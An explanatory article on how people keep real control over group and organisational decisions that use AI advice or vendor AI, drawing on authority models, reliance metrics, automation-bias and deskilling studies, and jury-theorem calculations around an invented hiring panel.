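# Keeping people in control of group decisions that use AI, and of judgement bought from AI vendors

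## What does it mean to control a decision that AI informs?

Human control over an AI-informed decision is the extent to which the people entitled to make the decision also determine its outcome. AI systems now give decision-makers summaries, analyses, options, rankings, scores and recommendations, together called *AI insight*. A committee or manager who receives AI insight often still makes the final decision, but this may give them a lot of control or very little, depending on what happened beforehand.

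A hiring panel shows the problem in both of the settings where it arises. Suppose that five people have to fill one post and that 200 people apply. The panel's employer has bought an AI system from an outside supplier. The system reads the applications and passes 5 of them to the panel. During the panel's meeting it also summarises the interviews and answers questions about the candidates. The panel picks 1. (The panel and all its numbers are an invention, for illustration.)

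The panel is a group using AI insight. Its five members know different things and want different things, but they must reach one answer, and they all receive the same summary. The employer is an organisation buying judgement. It is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the system is *vendor AI*, which an outside supplier built or runs. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) calls the employer's arrangement "stacked delegation", in which the employer delegates judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has already set. The vendor shapes the system's behaviour in training, the employer writes the instructions and the workflow around it, and the panel members choose what to ask and how to interpret the answers. Neither the employer nor the panel can change the training.

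In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, an executive at a technology company, writes that a recruiter who approves an AI-generated shortlist still has the authority to choose, but has less control over how the choice took shape. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens. Whether it happens to a particular panel depends on which parts of the decision AI was used for.

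### Where AI enters a decision

Research on automation has long split work into parts for this reason. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes the best-known split, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. Each part can be more or less automated, independently of the others. The scheme starts after somebody has defined the problem and ends when somebody has acted. Adding a stage before and a stage after, and separating producing options from judging them, gives seven stages.

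| Stage | What AI can supply | In the hiring panel |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | A goal, criteria, questions to ask | Drafts the job description |
| Gathering evidence | Searches, extracts, summaries | Condenses each CV to half a page |
| Forming options | Filters, new candidates for action | Cuts 200 applicants to 5 |
| Evaluating | Scores, rankings, objections | Ranks the 5 and lists their weak points |
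| Choosing | A recommendation or a default | Marks one name as "recommended" |
| Carrying out | Actions | Sends the offer and the rejections |
| Reviewing | Records and comparisons of results | Reports after a year on how the hire has done |

Park lists four reasons why organisations find AI attractive in decisions: it sorts incoming cases, proposes courses of action, summarises long material, and lets managers test trade-offs and what-ifs. All four come before the final choice, whereas a rule such as "a human must approve" protects the choice itself. The earlier stages also limit the later ones. If the filter drops a strong applicant, choosing carefully among the remaining five will not bring that person back. Review is less independent if the vendor's system also reports on how well the shortlist worked, because the employer then gets both the judgement and the evidence about it from one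 supplier.

A second distinction, between process support and content support, applies at every stage. *Process support* helps with how a group discusses, for example by summarising, managing turn-taking or prompting the group to hear from someone who disagrees, without arguing for an answer of the AI's own. *Content support* contributes facts, options or recommendations on the question being decided. Most of what researchers expect from an AI "team member" is content support. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work that includes providing information, testing assumptions, debating whether propositions hold and proposing solutions.

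In the panel's meeting, a reminder that two members have not spoken yet is process support, and the remark that the third candidate has never managed a budget is content support. A summary of the discussion so far is harder to classify, because it adds no new facts but a point it leaves out may never come up again. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, the organisational researcher Anita Williams Woolley says good design aims for AI that expands what people can "notice, remember, and reason through" while people provide context, judgement and accountability. Help with noticing and remembering can change the group's decision even though it looks like process support, because a group can only judge what it has noticed.

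### Formal and real authority

Long before AI gave advice, economists had explained how someone can hold the right to decide without actually deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

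Their model has two parties, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), and several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* costs her more effort. The agent learns it with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If she is not but the agent is, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

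*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − (the cost of her effort).

The middle term covers the case where real authority passes to the agent. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the agent's proposal goes through, although the principal could overrule it at any time. She is right to let it through, because some of the projects are bad enough that an uninformed guess would do worse than the proposal, and doing nothing earns her nothing. In this model, a poorly informed person can do no better than rubber-stamp the proposal, so telling people to take their approval duties more seriously may not change much. If the hiring panel had a 20% chance of properly informing itself about the applicants, and the AI always had a proposal, the AI's proposal would decide the outcome 80% of the time.

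The principal puts effort into becoming informed until a little more would not be worth the gain. Becoming informed gains her (1 − *αe*)*B*. Suppose the adviser always has a proposal, so *e* = 1. If *α* is 0.5, she gains half of *B*, and if *α* is 0.95, she gains a twentieth. So the better the adviser, the less reason she has to check and the larger the share of decisions the adviser settles, even when no one is careless or deceived.

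Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority downwards, and several of them fit a hiring panel. The conditions include overload, urgency, and having several superiors who must agree unanimously before they can intervene. Five panel members who need a consensus to reopen the shortlist will reopen it less often than one manager would. Timing also matters. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when the document arrives.

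Park applies the argument directly to AI, saying that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep formal sign-off. This seems mostly right, but the AI case differs from the original model in two ways. In the model, close supervision takes the boss's time and also discourages the agent, who stops looking for good projects if he expects to be overruled. Checking software doesn't discourage it, so that reason for a hands-off boss mostly disappears, and the only remaining drawback is the attention that checking takes. The second difference makes matters worse. The principal in the model knows *α*, but a panel using vendor AI has to guess it, because the vendor set the system's priorities out of the panel's sight. If the panel guesses too high, it will check less than it would if it knew the true value.

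Formal authority can still be useful to people who are uninformed. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who knows that one of the plausible projects would lose money can withhold approval until the agent gives her evidence she can verify that he is proposing a different one. Similarly, a panel with no time to read 200 applications can refuse to approve the shortlist until it has seen proof that everyone on it holds the required licence.

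### How much of the choice did the shortlist make?

One rough way to measure real authority is to count how many times each party halves the list of candidates. Narrowing 200 applicants to 1 takes log₂(200) = 7.6 halvings (200 to 100, 100 to 50, and so on). The AI cuts the list from 200 to 5, a fortyfold reduction, which is log₂(40) = 5.3 halvings. The panel's choice of 1 from 5 accounts for the other 2.3. So the AI does about 70% of the narrowing, though the file will record the decision as the panel's.

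Counting halvings is fairer to the panel than counting applicants. By headcount, the AI removed 195 of the 199 unsuccessful applicants, or 98%, which makes the panel's final choice look like a formality. Halvings give a cut from 2 to 1 the same weight as a cut from 200 to 100, and they can be added across stages. The AI's share of the halvings also depends heavily on the length of its list, and would have dropped to 43% if the AI had passed 20 names to the panel.

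The 70% figure holds only if the panel is equally likely to choose any of the five names. Suppose instead that the AI ranks them, and that over many such hires panels choose the top name 80% of the time and each of the others 5%. The uncertainty that remains once the ranking is known (its entropy, in information theory) is then 1.1 halvings, and the AI's share rises to 85%. But agreement alone doesn't show whether panels studied the files, because panels that studied all five independently and happened to agree with a good ranking would produce the same figures as panels that never opened them.

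A more basic limit is that the measure counts how far a step narrows the choice, but not how important the step is. If 120 of the 200 applicants lack a licence that the law requires, striking them out accounts for 1.3 halvings and involves no judgement. Choosing between the last two candidates may be the only hard part of the decision, yet it counts as a single halving.

Control also depends on who set the criteria for cutting applicants. A panel has kept far more than 30% of the control if it wrote the rule itself (the licence, five years' experience, fluent Portuguese) and the software applied it as a clerk would, but not if the vendor scores applicants for "fit" by its own formula. Many real cases probably fall in between. For example, the panel asks for someone who "communicates well", and the system sorts applicants by how it interprets that phrase. The count can also overstate the panel's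 control. If the AI drafted the job description, it had already influenced who applied before the count began at 200.

### From recommending to acting alone

AI systems that act as well as advise have their own scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) by the role left to the user. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help, as when a panel member asks for a summary of one CV. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, as when the panel mentions that budgets matter and the agent redoes the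 search. An *approver* hears from the agent only at specified risky points, such as before an offer goes out. An *observer* can only watch.

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), uses four coarser levels of autonomy: decision support, action within predefined rules, conditional autonomy with human approval for certain actions, and broad autonomy with little real-time human involvement. Decision support is by far the most common and broad autonomy is rare, but firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, according to the FCA's *The Mills Review*. That move is a choice, because autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, as Feng and colleagues argue. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

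When an agent acts first and people review later, they may accept decisions they would have rejected in advance. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for this arrangement, in which the agent needs no prior approval and the principal can stop the project afterwards at some loss to herself. She will stop it only if she would lose more by letting it continue. Suppose the hiring system sends an offer by itself and the panel can withdraw it within a week. Withdrawing an offer is unpleasant and perhaps expensive, so the panel will now accept a second-best candidate whom it would have turned down before the offer was sent.

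These autonomy scales measure what a system may do without a person's approval, which is not quite the same as how much control people have lost. Real authority can move to a system even when it needs approval for every action. The screening tool that did 70% of the narrowing is on the lowest step, decision support, because it takes no action. A system that automatically books interviews under rules the panel wrote ranks higher, though it has almost no influence on who gets the job.

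### Four tests of control

Zheng and colleagues, writing about scientific work, say that human approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise, they warn, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. Their conditions, plus one about learning from results, give four questions for checking whether a panel's approval is more than a signature.

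*Can people understand the basis of the advice?* The panel should be able to say which evidence and criteria put a candidate on the list, and what would have kept that candidate off it. They do not need to know how the model works inside. Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, so the presence of an explanation is weak evidence that the panel understands the basis of the advice.

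*Can they reach a different answer?* A panel that sees only five files can reorder them but cannot choose an applicant whose file it hasn't seen. To pass this test, the panel needs access to the other applications and time to open some of them.

To control a decision, people must be able to overrule the AI in practice, and formal authority doesn't guarantee this. If agreeing with the AI's ranking takes one click and departing from it takes a written defence to a senior manager, most people will agree. Bader likewise argues in the World Economic Forum article that oversight becomes ceremonial where managers must defend every departure from the algorithm.

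*Can they later find out who was right?* This is hard in hiring. The panel will see how its chosen candidate performs, but not how the 195 applicants who were filtered out would have performed, so the employer's records won't show whether the filter rejected good people. If the panel also interviewed a few of the 195, chosen at random, it could at least compare them with the shortlist.

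## Why do people accept AI judgements they could question?

A reviewer who has the evidence, the time to look further and real power to overrule the AI may still accept whatever it recommends. This may be a lapse or the best thing she could do, and an observer can't tell which without knowing what she would have answered alone.

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Many experiments therefore ask people to answer a question by themselves, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues to sort the cases where a person's first answer conflicts with the advice and one of the two is right.

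Suppose one member of the hiring panel marks 100 applications "interview" or "reject" before she sees what the AI recommends. (These numbers are invented too.) She and the AI agree on 70 applications and disagree on 30. The AI is right about 20 of those 30, and she is right about the other 10.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | What she does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
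| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 5 |

*Overreliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Incorrect self-reliance is a form of *underreliance*, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Two rates summarise the table:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance) = 4/10 = 40%

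relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 15/20 = 75%

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. This reviewer accepts the AI's wrong answer in 60% of the cases where her own answer was right.

The calculation leaves out the 70 cases where she had already reached the same answer as the AI, because nobody can tell from them whether its advice would have changed her mind. Including them can mislead badly. Her final decisions match the AI's in 91 cases out of 100, which looks like rubber-stamping, but in 70 of those 91 she had reached the same answer before seeing the AI's.

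Researchers don't all count overreliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older approach, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Suppose the reviewer and the AI were both wrong about 10 of the 70 applications they agreed on, and she left those answers alone. By the older count, the AI gave 20 pieces of wrong advice and she ended up agreeing with 16, so her overreliance rate is 80% instead of 60%. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

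### When accepting is the cheaper choice

One reason to accept advice is that checking it takes work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She gets a reward *R* if the final decision is right and pays a penalty *L* if it is wrong, so her stake in getting it right is *V* = *R* + *L*. Working out her own answer costs her effort worth *c*. If the AI is right with probability *a* and she is right with probability *h*, her expected payoffs are

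accept: *aR* − (1 − *a*)*L* = *aV* − *L*

work it out: *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *c* = *hV* − *L* − *c*.

Accepting is at least as good whenever

*h* − *a* ≤ *c*/*V*.

So she accepts the AI's judgement even when she is the better judge, as long as her advantage in accuracy is no larger than the effort cost divided by the stake. Suppose she is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, the effort of judging for herself costs her $3, and her stake is $50. Her advantage is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 3/50 = 0.06, so she accepts. Doing the work would gain her $2.50 on average and cost $3.

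Now suppose that the employer has $500 at stake in the same decision. The employer's threshold is 3/500 = 0.006, far below 0.05, so it would spend $3 of the reviewer's effort to gain $25. The reviewer isn't careless and knows exactly how accurate the AI is, but she bears the whole cost of checking and only a tenth of the loss from a mistake.

Changing either part of the fraction can change her decision. If a better-organised file cut her effort cost to $2, the threshold would drop to 0.04 and she would do the work with no change in pay. But if the AI is at least as accurate as she is, *h* − *a* is zero or negative, and she should accept its judgement however high the stake.

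The model crudely assumes that a reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or replaces it with her own. Real reviewers can also combine the two, for example by spending thirty seconds checking the one claim in a summary that looks odd. Where such quick checks catch errors, accepting the answer blindly is a worse choice than the formula implies.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work out an answer themselves and get it right. The reviewer collects the bonus only when she is right, so it has to equal *c*/*h*, about $3.53 in the example, to cancel her effort cost.

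They tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and a rough confidence level, then either accepted the label or went to another screen to choose one. People and the AI do about equally well on ten of the photographs, the AI does better on another ten, and people do better on the remaining ten. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

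| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted without trying | Accuracy | Accuracy where people do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, no bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself, only where the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's judgements but did little for overall accuracy. The flat bonus lowered accuracy slightly, while the targeted bonus raised it by one percentage point. Most of that benefit came from the photographs that people judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose by about 7 points. People offered the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs (23.6 on average, against 25.4 with no bonus).

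Acceptance of the AI's labels fell less than it appeared to. Under the flat bonus, people chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's label anyway at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% in the group with no bonus. Some of these matches were surely honest, because a person who looks hard at a clear photograph will often agree with the AI. But several participants wrote that they had done this for the money. An employer that rewards disagreement, or counts clicks on "reviewed independently", should expect the same behaviour.

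Paying for correct answers also requires knowing which answers were correct. This is easy with photographs, but rarely possible with applicants a hiring panel rejects.

### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

The reviewer in the effort model deliberately decides not to check, but other people fail to check without ever making that decision. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. It produces two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and acting on a wrong instruction. A hiring panel, for example, might fail to ask about an applicant whom the filter dropped, or might interview a weak candidate because the system ranked him first.

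The idea of this bias comes from studies of much simpler systems, and psychologists named it in the 1990s. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes two of the classic findings. Faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in simulated flights, and faulty computer output led radiologists to miss cancers.

Chatbots change the problem by supplying a whole answer with reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator while still thinking about the problem.

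In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer on some puzzles and, on others, the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

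The 80% is not an overreliance rate in the sense of the table above, because participants gave no answer before they saw the advice. The wrong advice was also the mistake that people tend to make unaided, so some of those who followed it would have given the same answer anyway. The accuracy figures are better evidence of the advice's effect. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to the AI, they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so the wrong advice led some people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

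They also didn't seem to notice how often the AI was wrong. Average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, though about half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. This is a problem for the effort model, in which a reviewer checks when she thinks it worthwhile. If the AI makes her more confident whether or not it is right, she will underestimate the benefit of checking.

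Would higher stakes help? In another of the experiments, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for every correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. That group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often as well. So they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. (The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.)

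Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. On the one puzzle that everyone did without AI, the paid group scored 64% and the control group 42%. When the AI was wrong, the two groups scored 46% and 31%. The incentives made people better at the puzzles, but a wrong answer from the AI still lowered their scores by 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points in the control group. This comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without AI.

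People varied a lot in how often they followed the AI's wrong advice. In the first experiment, those who reported more trust in AI did so more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did so less often. A screening question about trust might therefore help an employer judge who needs a second reader, though nobody in these experiments was doing their own job.

### Too much trust and too little

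People also reject good advice. Researchers call it *algorithm appreciation* when people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm aversion* when they give it less, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The same person can show both, depending on which errors she has seen.

Von Felten and colleagues saw people both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice in the same experiment. They asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI systems in turn. Both systems were right in half of the 60 cases shown, but one had learned from balanced data and the other from data full of dengue cases, so the second kept suggesting dengue. With the balanced system, people who had started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 55% of the time. With the dengue-heavy system, they did so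 only 12% of the time. They kept their own right answers more often (75%, up from 58%), but they were rejecting most of the advice they disagreed with, whether it was right or wrong.

People working with the dengue-heavy system distrusted it but still picked up its bias. As the session went on, they became more likely to diagnose dengue *before* seeing its advice on the new patient. This also weakens the method of asking people for a first answer, because after a few dozen cases that answer is no longer what they would have said if they had never used the AI.

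### Does better AI make people pay less attention?

Aghion and Tirole's model implies that people check a better adviser less. Dell'Acqua goes further in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, arguing that a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

His model is close to the effort model, but assumes that the reviewer is always right if she makes the effort. Suppose she finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's signal leaves a 15% chance of error, she does the work and gets the case right. If it leaves a 5% chance, she accepts the signal and is wrong 5% of the time. Combined accuracy is lowest somewhere between a useless AI, whose every answer she checks, and a perfect one, which she has no need to check. This result depends on effort guaranteeing the right answer. If her own work were only 85% accurate, she would do better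 to accept a signal that is 95% accurate than to check it.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. He told them how accurate their AI was, let them practise, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

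Attention did fall as quality rose. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, and those with the 85% AI about 19, roughly the same as recruiters with no AI at all. They followed the weaker AI's recommendations 53% of the time and the stronger AI's 74% of the time. (Clicks on the sections of an application, a second measure of effort, didn't differ reliably.)

The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters chose correctly in 72.3% of cases without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker AI and about 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-point gap between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). A difference appears only on a ten-point score that also counts the recruiters' confidence, and it is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The experiment is good evidence that people look less carefully when they have a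 better AI, but weak evidence that they decide worse.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation. They scored 74%, so their interventions lowered their score by about 11 points. On this reading, they intervened too much. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figures. They said the employer was "very pleased" with one system and "pleased" with the other, and this wording may have caused part of the effect.

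### Losing the skill to check

If people stop practising a judgement because an AI makes it for them, they may become worse at it, and then worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. Lost skill may also take longer to recover than lost attention, which can return the next day.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out *without* the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval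 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large change in a short time, but the study's design leaves room for other explanations. Nobody randomly assigned procedures to "before" and "after", so the season or the mix of patients may have differed. A decline could also reflect doctors paying less attention on days without the AI rather than losing skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines both learning and skill loss in a prospective trial of doctors with different amounts of experience.

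Patients benefit while doctors are using the AI. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. The improvement was clear among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among less experienced doctors. So a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI is always available and rarely wrong.

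The effort model implies, though, that skill loss can weaken people's control over decisions by removing their reason to check the AI. The reviewer who is right 85% of the time, working with an AI that is right 80% of the time, would check its advice if more were at stake. But if years of accepting that advice lowered her accuracy to 79%, no stake would make her check, because she would now be right to defer.

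### When accepting is right

Accepting AI advice is often the best decision. In a yes-or-no case, overruling the AI improves the result only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. The invented reviewer with her 100 applications overruled the AI nine times and was right in only four. With the AI's help she got 79 applications right, well above the 70 she would have got alone (60 where she and the AI agreed and 10 where they disagreed). But the AI alone got 80, so the employer would have done slightly better without her.

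In-Mind argues that overruling AI when it is right has become the more common failure as AI has improved. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists diagnosed a type of lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy, and an AI with about 80%. In-Mind suggests that people overrule such systems because they underrate them, even when shown the accuracy figures, and because people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. Similarly, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the practically perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still departed from about 15% of its recommendations and scored 85%.

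The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. Combining people and AI brought a gain when the people were more accurate than the AI, and a loss when the AI was more accurate.

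Those experiments mostly predate today's models, so their averages are out of date. The finding about relative skill is probably more durable. It suggests that as models overtake people at more tasks, more decisions will be ones where human intervention has tended to do harm.

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, which used a more recent kind of AI, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people consult and follow the chatbot at the same rates however reliable it is, access helps on average when it is right more than 36% of the time. Even in the experiment, where it was wrong on about half of the puzzles, average accuracy was about 51% with access and 46% without. Without the hidden instructions, a strong model would seldom miss puzzles like these, and accepting its answers without question would raise accuracy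 a lot on average.

However, average accuracy can hide the cases that a reviewer is there to catch. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI and corrects none of its mistakes, so her approval is no safeguard for the employer. She is most likely to be useful when she knows something the AI doesn't. For example, a candidate might tell the interview panel that his licence has lapsed, when the AI has only his CV. The panel should then overrule a recommendation to hire him even if the AI is right 95% of the time, because that figure is a poor guide to cases where the AI lacks the deciding fact.

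## Do groups catch AI errors better than individuals do?

An employer worried that a reviewer accepts every AI recommendation can give the decision to several people, hoping that one will notice what another misses. This works if the group members tend to make different mistakes. But AI advice can make their mistakes more alike, even while it makes each member more accurate.

Suppose that each of the five people on the hiring panel judges an applicant correctly 70% of the time, and that one member's mistakes are unrelated to another's. (These numbers are invented.) If the panel takes a majority vote, it is right whenever at least three members are right. There are ten ways for exactly three of the five to be right, five ways for exactly four, and one way for all five, so the chance is

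10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

If five people are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points but the vote's accuracy falls to 80%, because everyone is now wrong on the same questions.

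Real members would adopt the AI's answer in some cases and judge for themselves in others. The table assumes that each member does this separately from the others, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the members' own.

| How often each member adopts the AI's answer | Each member is right | The panel is right | The panel is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
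| One case in five | 72% | 84.8% | 61.1% |
| Half the time | 75% | 82.6% | 23.5% |
| Always | 80% | 80% | 0% |

A little shared advice improves the vote slightly, but a lot makes it worse. The last column falls much faster than overall accuracy, so a panel could lose most of its ability to catch the AI's errors before anyone noticed a change in the panel's results.

The calculation applies the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If each panel member were right only 45% of the time, a vote would lower the panel's accuracy to 41%.

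AI threatens the second condition in a way that people in a meeting can't easily see. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a single, authoritative source that many people consult privately. If three members of a five-person panel have each asked the same chatbot about a candidate the evening before, the other two will hear three people agree and may mistake that for three independent opinions.

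But using AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), one group had AI help on the first 15 cases and none on the next 15. On the later cases, its members shared fewer errors than people who had never had AI help (a common-error score of 18 against 32). Members of another group, which had some AI help during training, became more accurate individually than the people without AI, but shared errors reduced the group's accuracy slightly more when the researchers pooled its judgements.

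### Two people watching one machine

Long before chatbots, Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person helps catch automation errors by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students flew simulated flights as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and an automated monitor announced when something needed a response. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

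On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do reliably better than individuals on either count, although a second person watching independently should have helped a lot. If each of two people misses 31% of events (1.85 out of 6) and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

However, the second crew member had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Many committees are similar, with one member who has read the file and others who have work of their own. But this arrangement is a weak test of what two attentive people could do.

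Training helped a little. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of the monitor's wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those given ordinary instructions. Telling people that they *must* verify the monitor's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of missed events.

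### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied groups that had to reach agreement through discussion, whereas Skitka's crews mainly had to keep watch. They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a defendant's profile and the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that many US states have used. Of the participants, 93 decided alone and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed the cases by text chat. After practice cases with feedback, each individual or group judged six defendants.

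| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Matched it when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched it when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, groups reached the right answer in 32% of cases and individuals in 47%. This is the older way of counting overreliance, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

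Judging from the chat logs, this may have happened because the AI's prediction was the first message in every chat. Many groups began by discussing it, and some also used it to settle disagreements. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. That is a sensible way to break a tie if the AI is more accurate than a coin toss. But disagreement is also a sign that a case should be examined more closely, and these groups had a reason to stop examining it once they could defer to the AI.

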